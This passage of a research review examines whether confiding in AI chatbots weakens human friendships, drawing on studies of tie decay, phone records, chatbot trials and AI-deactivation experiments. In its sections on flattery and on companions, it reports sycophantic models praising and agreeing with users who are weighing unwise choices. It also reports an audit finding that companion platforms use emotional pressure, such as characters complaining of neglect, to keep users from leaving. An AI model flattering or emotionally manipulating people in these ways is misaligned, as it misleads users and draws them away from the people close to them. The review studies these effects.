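| Raeder and colleagues | One person ringing another | 4 weeks | 57% | 5 weeks |
| Roberts and Dunbar | A friend's place in the inner layer | 18 months | 49% | 17 months |
| Roberts and Dunbar | A relative's place in the inner layer | 18 months | 70% | 3 years |
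| Live Science, on the Dutch panel | The role of confidant or helper | 7 years | 30% | 4 years |
| Live Science, on the Dutch panel | Any place in the network | 7 years | 48% | 6.6 years |

None of these half-lives can go directly into the formula, because they describe ties that ended or changed, and a strong tie can weaken for a long time before it ends. Even with a half-life of six months and no contact at all, Mira and Jonas's tie of strength 35 would take about two and a half years to fall to 1, the strength of a single fresh call. The slow loss of ties in surveys could therefore reflect either slow or fairly quick weakening, and counts of lost ties cannot show which.

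### Relatives, close friends and old friends

Ties to relatives and friends change so differently that one decay rate cannot describe both. The school leavers grew closer to their relatives, by about 0.3 points from one survey to the next, while their closeness to friends fell by about 0.6. Relatives who dropped out of the inner layer lost no closeness, but friends who did lost a good deal. *The costs of family and friends* (2011), an earlier analysis of 25 students over 18 months, found that friendships suffered more than family ties when people were in touch less often or did less together. If Mira confides in a chatbot instead of her sister, their relationship will probably survive, but a friendship would be more at risk from the same change.

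Whether close friendships resist decay better than weak ones depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a proportion of the starting rating. Roberts and Dunbar expected inner-layer friendships to hold up better, but closeness to these friends fell by about as many points as closeness to other friends. A fall from 9 to 8 removes a ninth of the rating, while a fall from 4 to 3 removes a quarter. Similar losses in points therefore fit Porter's suggestion that strong ties decay more slowly in proportion. They fit a single exponential rate less well, because strong ties would then lose more points than weak ones. The practical effect also differs, because a friend who slips from 9 to 8 is still someone to confide in.

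The evidence on old friendships conflicts more sharply. Tulin, Mollenhorst and Volker (2020), in *Whom do we lose?*, studied the confidants and practical helpers of 441 Dutch adults who took part in both the 2007 and 2014 waves of the panel. They left out relatives because too few of those ties ended to analyse. The risk of losing a tie fell steeply over the first ten years of acquaintance and hardly changed after about twenty. Burt found the same pattern among bankers and called it the liability of newness. Among the school leavers, however, old friendships lost as much closeness as recent ones.

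The age of the friendships probably explains most of the conflict. Half of the school leavers' friendships were no more than three years old, so nearly all of their friendships were in the period when the Dutch adults' ties were also most at risk. The Dutch finding fits exchange theory, which predicts that ties with little shared history are the most at risk. But it does not show that friendships grow sturdier with time, because fragile friendships may end early, so that only those that were sturdy from the start reach their twentieth year.

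The kind of contact matters as well. Among the school leavers, women's friendships held up when the friends talked more often, and men's when they did more things together. If that were generally true, talking to AI about troubles instead of to friends would weaken women's friendships more than men's, but the finding comes from 12 women and 13 men. Tulin and colleagues found that each additional setting in which two people met, such as work, a club or the neighbourhood, was associated with an 18% lower risk of losing the tie. Friends who share several settings would still have reasons to meet if they took their troubles to a chatbot.

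The school leavers also provide a rough test of the formula. At the first survey, they had been in touch with half of their friends within the past day. At the last survey, they had been in touch with half within the past 27 days. If contact fell by 90% when they left school, about 14 months before the last survey, then with a six-month half-life their friendships should have lost about 70% of their strength. Average closeness fell by only about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. Ratings of closeness don't translate directly into tie strength, and people may still feel close to someone they no longer see. But the gap is large enough to suggest that feelings fade much more slowly than contact, or that something other than the number of contacts sustains them.

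### People replace ties and make up for gaps

In the formula, each tie depends only on its own contacts. The formula doesn't account for a person who has lost touch with one friend calling another, or calling the same friend for longer. Phone records suggest that people do both.

Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012), in *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, analysed the calls of 24 students over 18 months as they left school. On average, women made 25% of their calls to the person they rang most and 48% to their top three, and men 20% and 40%. The people students rang changed a great deal, including those at the top. Of everyone a student rang in either the first or the second half-year, only 22% on average appeared in both, and the figure was 27% between the second and third. Yet the way each student divided calls among people hardly changed. A student's pattern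 in one half-year typically resembled their own pattern in the next much more than it resembled anyone else's.

A much larger study, published in 2013 by Giovanna Miritello and colleagues, found a similar stability in the number of ties. It analyzed the phone activity of about 20 million people over 19 months. Each person could keep only a limited number of ties active, and people tended to take up new ones about as fast as they dropped old ones. The number stayed fairly steady both for people who kept the same few contacts throughout and for those who changed theirs constantly.

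People also partly make up for gaps within a relationship by talking longer afterwards. In 2017 Kunal Bhattacharya and colleagues reported that when two people who seldom rang each other had left a longer gap than usual, their next call tended to last longer. Each doubling of the gap added about the same number of minutes. Suppose two friends talk for 10 minutes after a week and 13 minutes after a fortnight. Switching from weekly to fortnightly calls would halve the number of calls but cut their talking time by only 35%, from 20 minutes a fortnight to 13. If the strength of the tie were proportional to minutes instead of calls, it would fall by 35% too.

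These habits are evidence against simple decay because they help restore what a person has lost. In the formula, a 20% cut in someone's contacts lowers the total strength of their ties by 20% for as long as the cut lasts. In the phone records, however, people who lost one contact called others more. If Jonas hears less from Mira and starts calling his cousin, he keeps roughly as much company as before and has less reason to turn to a chatbot himself, which lowers the feedback gain.

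But the studies do not settle whether people would make up for contact lost to AI. Saramäki and colleagues think the patterns probably reflect limits on time, memory and emotional effort. If people have a roughly fixed amount of time and attention for confiding, a chatbot can take part of it, as a new friend does. Roberts and Dunbar found that students who made more new friends in the first nine months lost more closeness to old friends and relatives over the next nine. When a new friend takes the time, someone gains the closeness that an old friend loses, but no one gains it when a chatbot does. And if people seek company only until they have had enough, as Homans's idea of declining value suggests, a chatbot might reduce how much they seek.

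Falling in love may be the closest human parallel to confiding in an AI, since it also brings a new confidant who can take up much of a person's time. In *Romantic relationship formation, maintenance and changes in personal networks*, Rözer, Mollenhorst and Volker (2015) used data from 2008 and 2011 on 6,640 Germans aged 16 to 39. People had fewer contacts outside the family after they started dating, but the number rose again after two years of dating, and after two years of living together. A study that ended after the first year would have missed this recovery. The comparison with AI is loose because a romantic partner brings friends and relatives, who may account for some of the recovery.

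### When something outside cuts contact

In most of this evidence, a fall in contact may result from a weakening tie rather than cause it, because people who like each other less also call each other less. The cleanest evidence on α comes from cases in which something outside the relationship reduced contact. Leaving school is partly such a case. The end of exams separated the students whether or not they had tired of each other, but they still chose which friends to keep up with.

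Daniel Carmody and colleagues (2022) studied the email network of a large North American university whose researchers had to leave campus in 2020. Over 18 months, the closure caused the loss of more than 4,800 weak ties, meaning ties between distant parts of the university. Some weak ties came back when people returned for part of the week. Carmody and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to new ties not forming, because researchers no longer ran into people they did not already know.

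A 2021 study of Microsoft by Longqi Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They followed about 61,000 of the company's American employees through the first half of 2020 and estimated that company-wide remote work cut the share of collaboration time employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. In *Contingent bridge supervision*, Burt discusses research of this kind and notes that strong ties within groups lasted during remote work, while ties between groups tended to dissolve.

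Both studies count messages and meetings between colleagues, which are weak evidence of how close people feel. Still, they suggest that strong ties survive a large, involuntary loss of face-to-face contact for at least several months, as long as people have other ways to stay in touch. Some weak ties also returned, which matters for the suspected loop because a reversible loss is less likely to push a population past a tipping point.

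The resilience of strong ties under lockdown is only partial evidence that they would survive if people turned to AI for support. When campuses closed, people lost chance meetings but had as many reasons to ask for help as before, and many rang close friends from home. A chatbot would leave chance meetings in place but give people fewer reasons to ask others for help, including close friends.

### The confidants who seemed to disappear

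A famous finding that Americans' support networks had shrunk was largely a measurement error. In 1985 and 2004, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults, asked people who they had discussed important matters with in the past six months. In 2006, Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and Matthew Brashears reported that the average number of names had fallen from 2.94 to 2.08 and that the share of people who named nobody had risen from 10% to nearly 25%. Newspapers reported that Americans were losing their friends.

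Other sociologists doubted that so much had changed so quickly. Claude Fischer argued in 2009 that the result was probably an artefact, since it fitted badly with other evidence on how Americans socialised. In 2013 Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found a likely cause. Some interviewers in 2004 had recorded improbably large numbers of people with no confidants, while others had recorded very few. Each name led to further questions about that person, so an interview without names was much shorter. Paik and Sanchagrin concluded that interviewer effects accounted for much of the apparent collapse.

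If chatbots had spread between those two surveys, they would have seemed an obvious cause of the difference, and a study comparing the two years might have seemed to confirm the loop. In the Dutch panel, the average number of confidants and helpers hardly changed over seven years. In *Changes in personal relationships* (2014), Mollenhorst and colleagues advise care in interpreting changes in networks measured with a single question.

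That advice is especially important for research on AI. Suppose Mira now discusses important matters with a chatbot but still plays football with Jonas every Thursday and would ask him to drive her to hospital. If a survey asked only whom she discusses important matters with, she might leave Jonas out, and he would be recorded as a lost tie even though she had only changed what she tells him. The study would then mistake diversion for the loss of ties it is supposed to cause. The Dutch panel's researchers guarded against this by asking many questions about different kinds of help and company. They also showed people the names they had given in 2007 but not in 2014, and asked whether they were still in touch. In the sample that Tulin and colleagues analysed, this restored only 15 ties. The same check could restore many more in a study of AI users, who may have changed what they tell their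 friends more than whether they see them.

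## Whether AI changes whom people turn to

The suspected loop can start only if talking to AI about one problem makes people less likely to take the next one to a friend. Several research groups have tested this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of conversation and asking afterwards whom they would rather talk to. Preferences mostly moved towards AI when the conversations were personal, and flattery increased the shift. It is less clear whether people then asked their friends for less help.

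### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group got a personal prompt every day, such as asking for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Another got an impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest could talk about anything. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed enough of the tasks to be included.

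Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Socialising was measured on a scale from 0 to 5, which counts the friends and relatives whom a person has recently heard from, can confide in and could ask for help. The score fell by about 0.02 points a week, or roughly 0.08 over the month. Fang and colleagues point out that either change could reflect the holidays or the time of year, since everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

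Comparing the topics avoids this problem because people were assigned topics at random. Those with personal prompts socialised about as much as those who could talk about anything. In one analysis they ended up lonelier by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but that analysis seems to have treated each person's five answers as coming from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. In a second analysis that accounted for repeated answers, the difference could easily have been due to chance. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives may explain both their longer use and these outcomes. On average, people talked to the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day.

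*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed another question from the same trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants marked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues: a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face, or no preference. They could tick more than one option.

| Daily topic | Chose a person, before | Chose a person, after | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after |
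|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% | 75.1% | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | 20.2% | 19.0% |

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues report that the share of the personal group choosing a person fell by 10.3% and the share choosing AI rose by 11.6%, but both figures are percentage points. Relative to their starting levels, the share choosing a person fell by about an eighth and the share choosing AI rose by more than a third. Many more people still chose a person than chose AI.

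The study had no group without AI, but the non-personal group partly makes up for this. Its members talked to the same chatbot over the same weeks and hardly changed their preferences, so neither the season nor growing familiarity with ChatGPT is likely to explain the shift. Personal conversations lowered the choice of a person by 8.8 points and raised the choice of AI by 12.8 points relative to this group.

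About one in ten conversations in the open-ended group involved emotional support, or about three in the month, compared with 43% in the personal group. Yet the choice of AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group, by 9.5 points. A few emotional conversations may be enough to change people's answers, although the choice of a person fell less in the open-ended group, and that fall could have been due to chance.

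The comparison is flawed because the groups differed before the month began: 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each, random assignment would very rarely produce a gap this large. The most likely cause is that different kinds of people dropped out of each group, since more than half of those who enrolled are missing from the analysis. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preference for AI, but that cannot correct for every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

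### How one conversation affects the next choice

Someone who tells a colleague about a problem and gets a warm response is likely to go back to that colleague. This is an example of path dependence, in which one choice makes the same choice more likely next time. In two laboratory experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Shi and colleagues tested whether the same happens with AI.

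Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The human listeners and the AI had the same instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, 944 people said whether they would prefer an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

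Talking to a person changed people's preferences more than talking to the AI did. Among those who talked to the AI, about 68% had preferred AI beforehand, and the figure changed by only 2 points. Among those who talked to a person, about 62% had preferred AI, and the figure fell by nearly 17 points. The comparison is rough, because the first question was about an experience people had just recalled and the second was about a future one. The groups also differed slightly, because the software sent people to the AI if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes.

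The change in beliefs fits this reading. Most participants had expected a stranger to judge them more than an AI would. After talking to a stranger, they rated people 1.23 points less judgmental than before on a seven-point scale. Talking to the AI raised their opinion of its emotional support by 1.07 points, but talking to a stranger did not raise their opinion of human support. Those who had wanted a human listener got less support than they had expected.

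Path dependence therefore works in both directions. A person who keeps taking embarrassing problems to a chatbot learns that it responds kindly, and misses the experiences that would have shown her that people are less harsh than she fears. But one good conversation with a person may lead her to confide in people again.

This could add about three requests to the loop for every ten diverted to AI, by a rough calculation that assumes people always choose as they did in the laboratory. Having one conversation with AI instead of a person would raise the chance that the next problem also goes to AI by 70.1 − 45.5 = 24.6 percentage points, or h = 0.246. The effect on the problem after that would be 0.246², or about 0.06, and so on. The total is 0.246/(1 − 0.246) ≈ 0.33 further requests per diverted request.

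None of this requires a weakened tie, so h is separate from the feedback gain g, but the two would reinforce each other. An initial shift s would grow to

s/(1 − g − h), as long as g + h is less than 1.

With g = 0.2 and h = 0.25, a shift of 2 percentage points would become 3.6 points instead of 2.5, and the tipping point would come at g = 0.75 instead of 1. The true value of h is probably smaller for close friends, because the participants chose between an AI and a stranger and answered within minutes of the chat. But a lasting change of habit could make it larger.

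### What flattery adds

AI systems often agree with their users and praise them whether or not they are right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of sycophancy on close relationships in five studies with 3,075 American adults. All the conversations used GPT-4o, with a flattering version instructed to support the user's views and a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

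People looking for advice said they wanted understanding and encouragement much more from someone close to them than from AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In a second study, people who discussed a personal problem with the flattering AI felt more understood and encouraged than those who used the neutral one, but did not find it more informative. Flattery therefore provides the kind of support that people mostly want from friends and relatives.

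A third study comes closest to testing whether talking to a chatbot leaves Mira with no reason to ring Jonas. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a problem and name the person they would normally take it to. People who discussed the problem with a flattering AI were more likely than the neutral group to feel that they had talked about it enough. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, meaning that about 60% of the flattered group scored above the neutral group's average, compared with 50% if flattery made no difference. The flattered group also expected to need slightly more effort to make the person they had named understand. Both effects were larger when that person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

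The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. Compared with neutral AI, flattering AI narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. People in the flattered group rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but reported spending as much time with others as before.

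Thibaut and Kelley's theory predicts this combination if flattery raises the comparison level, the standard by which people judge what they get from others. Flattered participants did not feel significantly less understood by the people around them, but on average they felt almost as understood by the AI as by those people. This narrower gap accounted for about 40% of the fall in satisfaction. Mira could think Jonas listens as well as he did before and still enjoy their talks less.

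The effect is small. Participants rated their social life in general, but if satisfaction with a particular friendship also fell by 0.2 standard deviations, the correlation of 0.65 between satisfaction and commitment in studies of the investment model would imply about 0.13 standard deviations less commitment to that friendship. This assumes the correlation is causal.

Flattery may also have been unusually likely to do harm in these conversations, because Ibrahim and colleagues picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The trial had a group without AI, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked preferences for advice every week. The main results therefore show what flattery adds to a conversation with AI, but not how far a neutral chatbot draws people away from their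 friends. That effect could be larger or smaller than the effect of flattery.

The size of someone's social network made no detectable difference to the main results on flattery. In a fifth study, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. They chose it because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to, but they did not rate its advice as more useful. Shi and colleagues note that firms that measure success by time spent and return visits have an incentive to train agreeable systems.

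### AI that behaves like a friend

Kirk and colleagues tested warmth instead of agreement, using a steering vector to adjust the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. Turning the vector up made the model joke, claim feelings and express interest in a lasting bond with the user, while turning it down made the model formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British participants to one of five settings and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

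People who had talked to the warmer versions had a stronger wish for AI companionship in the future, by 5.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Emotional topics raised that wish by 7.5 points compared with political ones. In a separate trial, 1,506 people each had a single conversation, and a month later neither warmth nor topic had made a reliable difference. Path dependence in ordinary life may therefore require repeated use, even if one conversation can change an answer given minutes later.

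People came to want the AI more even though they enjoyed it less. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the advantage was only 4 points. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder at the thought of the conversations ending. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Shi and colleagues attribute path dependence to good experiences that raise people's opinion of AI. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that something closer to habit could also keep people coming back after they enjoy the conversations less.

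Moderately warm versions created the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway in warmth between an unadjusted Llama and the versions that created the most attachment, and that models had been growing warmer since 2023.

After four weeks, though, warmth had not measurably changed a combined score for loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations (uncertainty range −0.02 to 0.10), so a large effect within a month is unlikely. Participants also rated only their wish for AI companionship, without weighing it against human company, and someone can want more of both.

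### Feeling heard, and whether the relief lasts

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, attributes much of the appeal of AI companions to feeling heard, the sense that a listener has paid attention and understood. In his and his colleagues' experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard explained the relief better than the AI's conversational skill did. Over a week of daily use, the companion relieved loneliness each day, but the benefit did not build up.

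Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, ran a two-week trial in which first-semester university students each day texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a short journal entry. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the University of British Columbia's report on the 296 participants.

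De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. He adds that a fellow student may offer a way into a wider circle of friends, which a chatbot cannot. That would be an advantage of human contact more than a fault in the trial, since many friendships start that way.

The two sets of findings can both be true because they cover different periods. Ruo-Ning Li told 404 Media, a technology news site, that people feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, but her trial found no gain after two weeks.

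The short-term relief may matter more for the loop, because it comes on the evening when Mira feels bad and decides whether to ring Jonas. If the chatbot makes that evening bearable, she may not ring, even if a month of such evenings leaves her lonelier than a month of phone calls would have. But if she stays lonely, her loneliness may also lead her back to people. She might ring Jonas on Saturday, in which case the chatbot would only have delayed the call. Distinguishing delay from replacement would require following people's requests for support from day to day, which none of these trials did.

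De Freitas also suggests that AI companions may draw on people's wish to give care as well as to receive it. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, for example by having the character complain of neglect. Users who feel responsible for a character may give it some of the care they would otherwise give a friend. Jonas could then lose Mira's help as well as her requests. De Freitas presents this as a prediction for future studies to test.

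### Why a preference is weaker evidence than a request

Nearly all of these results are people's answers about whom they would like to talk to, and those answers depend heavily on which human they have in mind. In Shi and colleagues' laboratory studies and an earlier survey, between 63% and 76% of people chose AI over an anonymous participant. In the 28-day trial, where the question left people free to think of a friend, a partner or a therapist, 82% chose a person and 25% chose AI.

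Ratings of empathy are an even poorer guide to whom people will turn to. *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* describes four studies in which 691 participants could choose to receive an empathetic reply from a person or from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time but then rated the AI's replies as more empathetic, according to the website of Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who was one of the researchers.

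Answering a survey question also takes almost no effort, whereas asking someone for support takes effort and has consequences. To ring Jonas, Mira has to find a time, risk being a burden and perhaps listen to his problems in return, so she could turn to AI more often than her stated preference suggests. Habit and affection could have the opposite effect, since she may ring Jonas every Sunday without thinking of it as seeking support. If she ticked both a person and a chatbot at the start of a month-long trial and only the chatbot at the end, that would count as a shift away from people, but she might be ringing Jonas only once less a month, or just as often as before. Participants who have spent 28 days discussing personal matters with ChatGPT at the researchers' request may also guess what answer the researchers expect.

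The weakest evidence comes from imagined situations. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments, with 167 and 350 students. After reading or watching a scenario about an emotionally intelligent chatbot, the students reported less interest in socialising offline. They had not used the chatbot, so their answers may only reflect their beliefs about how such chatbots affect people.

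Choices that require people to give something up are more informative. Across nine experiments with over 6,000 participants (Neuroscience News, *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*), some people chose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a human. Many were willing to wait days or weeks for the human reply, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025). This counts against the idea that convenience alone will draw most requests to AI, although someone in distress at two in the morning may be less patient than a study participant.

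Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the month, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once, though people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Saying goodbye shows some attachment to the AI, but participants did not have to choose between the AI and a friend.

A survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which De Freitas cites, comes closer to counting diverted requests. A third said they had, at least once, taken a serious or important matter to an AI companion instead of a person. They were reporting what they had done, and in each case they could have talked to a person. But a teenager who did this once would give the same answer as one who does it every week, so the figure does not give a diversion share.

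## Whether AI use reduces contact with people

Jonas loses something when Mira calls or sees him less often, not when she tells a survey that she would now rather talk to AI. Some studies have therefore looked at contact itself, or at the loneliness that may follow when contact falls. In the study with the strongest design, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people. Trials that gave people a chatbot for a few weeks mostly found no change. A year-long survey found less contact among heavier users, but could not show whether the heavier use or the lower contact came first.

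### Two weeks without AI

Most experiments give people a chatbot, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for conversations on other devices. Because both groups had agreed to give up AI, any difference between them is less likely to come from a wish to please the researchers.

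Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. This is a small change, about enough to make an average person less lonely than 54 in every 100 others instead of 50. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and feeling more supported (by 0.10). Their time spent socialising rose by 0.13, which could be due to chance, although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Hours worked did not differ. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16, but only 442 people answered that survey.

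These estimates are imprecise. Judging from the reported p-values, the rise in in-person contact could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.34 standard deviations, and the fall in loneliness from 0.01 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more. An estimate that is smaller than a study was designed to detect, and only just significant, is more likely to be too high than too low.

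Unequal dropout could also bias the comparison. In the two-week group, 86% answered the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71. If control participants whose social lives were going well were more likely to drop out, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group.

By a rough calculation, if the control group had stayed at the same rate as the other group, about 37 more of its members would have answered. They would have made up 13.5% of the 274 control participants remaining. To account for the whole gap in loneliness, those 37 people would have had to improve by 0.099/0.135 ≈ 0.73 standard deviations more than the control participants who stayed. To account for the gap in in-person contact, the difference would have had to be about 1.4 standard deviations. Differences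 that large are unlikely, but smaller ones could explain part of the result. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for dropout and got estimates of similar size.

The participants were also willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening might refuse that offer, so the trial provides little evidence about the users most relevant to the suspected loop. Participants reported their own contact, and people who have just given up AI may notice their conversations more and so report more of them. But about a fifth of the people who finished in the two-week group did not fully abstain, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

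Losing AI also differs from never having had it. Suppose a woman uses ChatGPT to build complicated spreadsheets, then loses access and asks a colleague for help with one. Before ChatGPT existed, she might never have attempted such spreadsheets. In the trial, that conversation would count as contact that AI had displaced, even though AI had created the need for it.

### Recipes, spreadsheets and other practical questions

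Few of these participants had been using AI mainly as a confidant. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Confiding in AI instead of other people is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

Participants' written answers suggest that practical questions played a part. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. In 7.7% of the answers, people mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 18.8%, they described seeking more interaction in general, and in 9.2% they credited free time or fewer distractions. But people reported little or no change in their social life slightly more often (42.3%) than an improvement (41.5%).

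Practical questions matter to the loop because they also bring people into contact. The agents in Blau's study, for example, came to like each other while helping with each other's cases. The diversion share p doesn't count practical questions, so a person with a p of zero could still lose touch with colleagues by taking all her work questions to a chatbot.

Suppose Mira asks people 40 practical questions and confides five worries each month, and AI takes over a fifth of each. She then has eight fewer practical exchanges and confides one fewer worry. The tie-decay formula adds 1 for every contact, so losing the practical exchanges would do eight times as much damage. Molm's experiments suggest that confiding a worry strengthens a tie more than asking a practical question does, because it involves risk. The two losses would be equal if confiding one worry were worth eight practical questions,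 but none of these studies measured that ratio.

The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference. This may be because people gradually lose the habit of asking others and so have more to regain when they stop using AI. But people chose when to sign up, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

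If AI use had already ended many of participants' friendships, two weeks would hardly have been enough to rebuild them. More probably, participants still had these friends but had been in touch with them less. Like the return of weak ties when researchers came back to campus, this quick recovery counts against a tipping point.

### A year of Character.AI

The longest study of people who use AI for company is Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users. It had 1,182 respondents, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. Zhang and colleagues scored how far chatbots had become part of each person's daily life, how much people used them as companions and how freely they confided in them. At the second survey, people who scored one standard deviation higher on one of these measures spent 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, after adjusting for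 age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used the site. If it were a simple correlation, even the larger figure would explain only about 3% of the variation in time spent with people.

The panel cannot show whether contact with people fell, because only the second survey asked about it. That survey used one question, with six answers ranging from less than ten minutes a day to more than three hours. People reported their contact and their chatbot use in the same questionnaire, so a link between the two would not show that one caused the other. For example, someone who had just moved to a new city might see few people and use Character.AI a lot because of the move.

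The other weakness is that 63% of the original participants did not return. Nearly all of them had left Prolific, the website through which Zhang and colleagues recruited them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, reported lower well-being and were more often single. Zhang and colleagues used such measured differences to estimate each person's chance of returning, then adjusted the results accordingly. This correction cannot remove bias from differences they did not measure, so the true association could be stronger or weaker than the one they found.

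About a quarter of those who returned, 108 people, had stopped using chatbots by then. If the loop were strong for most users, fewer would probably have stopped.

### Who turns to AI in the first place

Any comparison of AI users with non-users has a selection problem, because people may choose AI when they already have few ties. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, AI use has no effect on contact with people. Half of the adults are sociable and spend three hours a day with others, and half are solitary and spend one. Ten of the sociable people and 25 of the solitary ones use an AI companion. The 35 users then average about 1.6 hours a day with people, and the 65 non-users about 2.2. A survey would show users spending about 40 minutes less a day with people, even though AI use did not cause the difference.

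Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The companions could have lowered their well-being, or people with lower well-being could have been more likely to seek support from them.

Repeated surveys of the same people can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. They asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People whose chatbot use had increased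 also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Together, these links would form a feedback loop within one person.

However, Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure captures a fairly stable view of oneself, which chatbot use would change only slightly, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily.

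That explanation may be right, but a difficult year could also make someone feel more isolated and use chatbots more, without either causing the other. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events to account for this. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who had gone through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

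Their survey also provides some evidence against a strong loop. In each round, 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially, and the average frequency of use did not change significantly over the year. A strong loop should have increased average use, unless some people cut back enough to offset the increase among others. Neither loneliness measure tracks how much contact people have, so even the links Folk and Dunn found may involve how people feel about their friendships more than how often they see their friends.

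### Evidence that AI leaves contact alone or adds to it

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The groups did not differ in loneliness, in how they rated their friendships and social lives, or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users and 62% of the word-game players had continued their activity.

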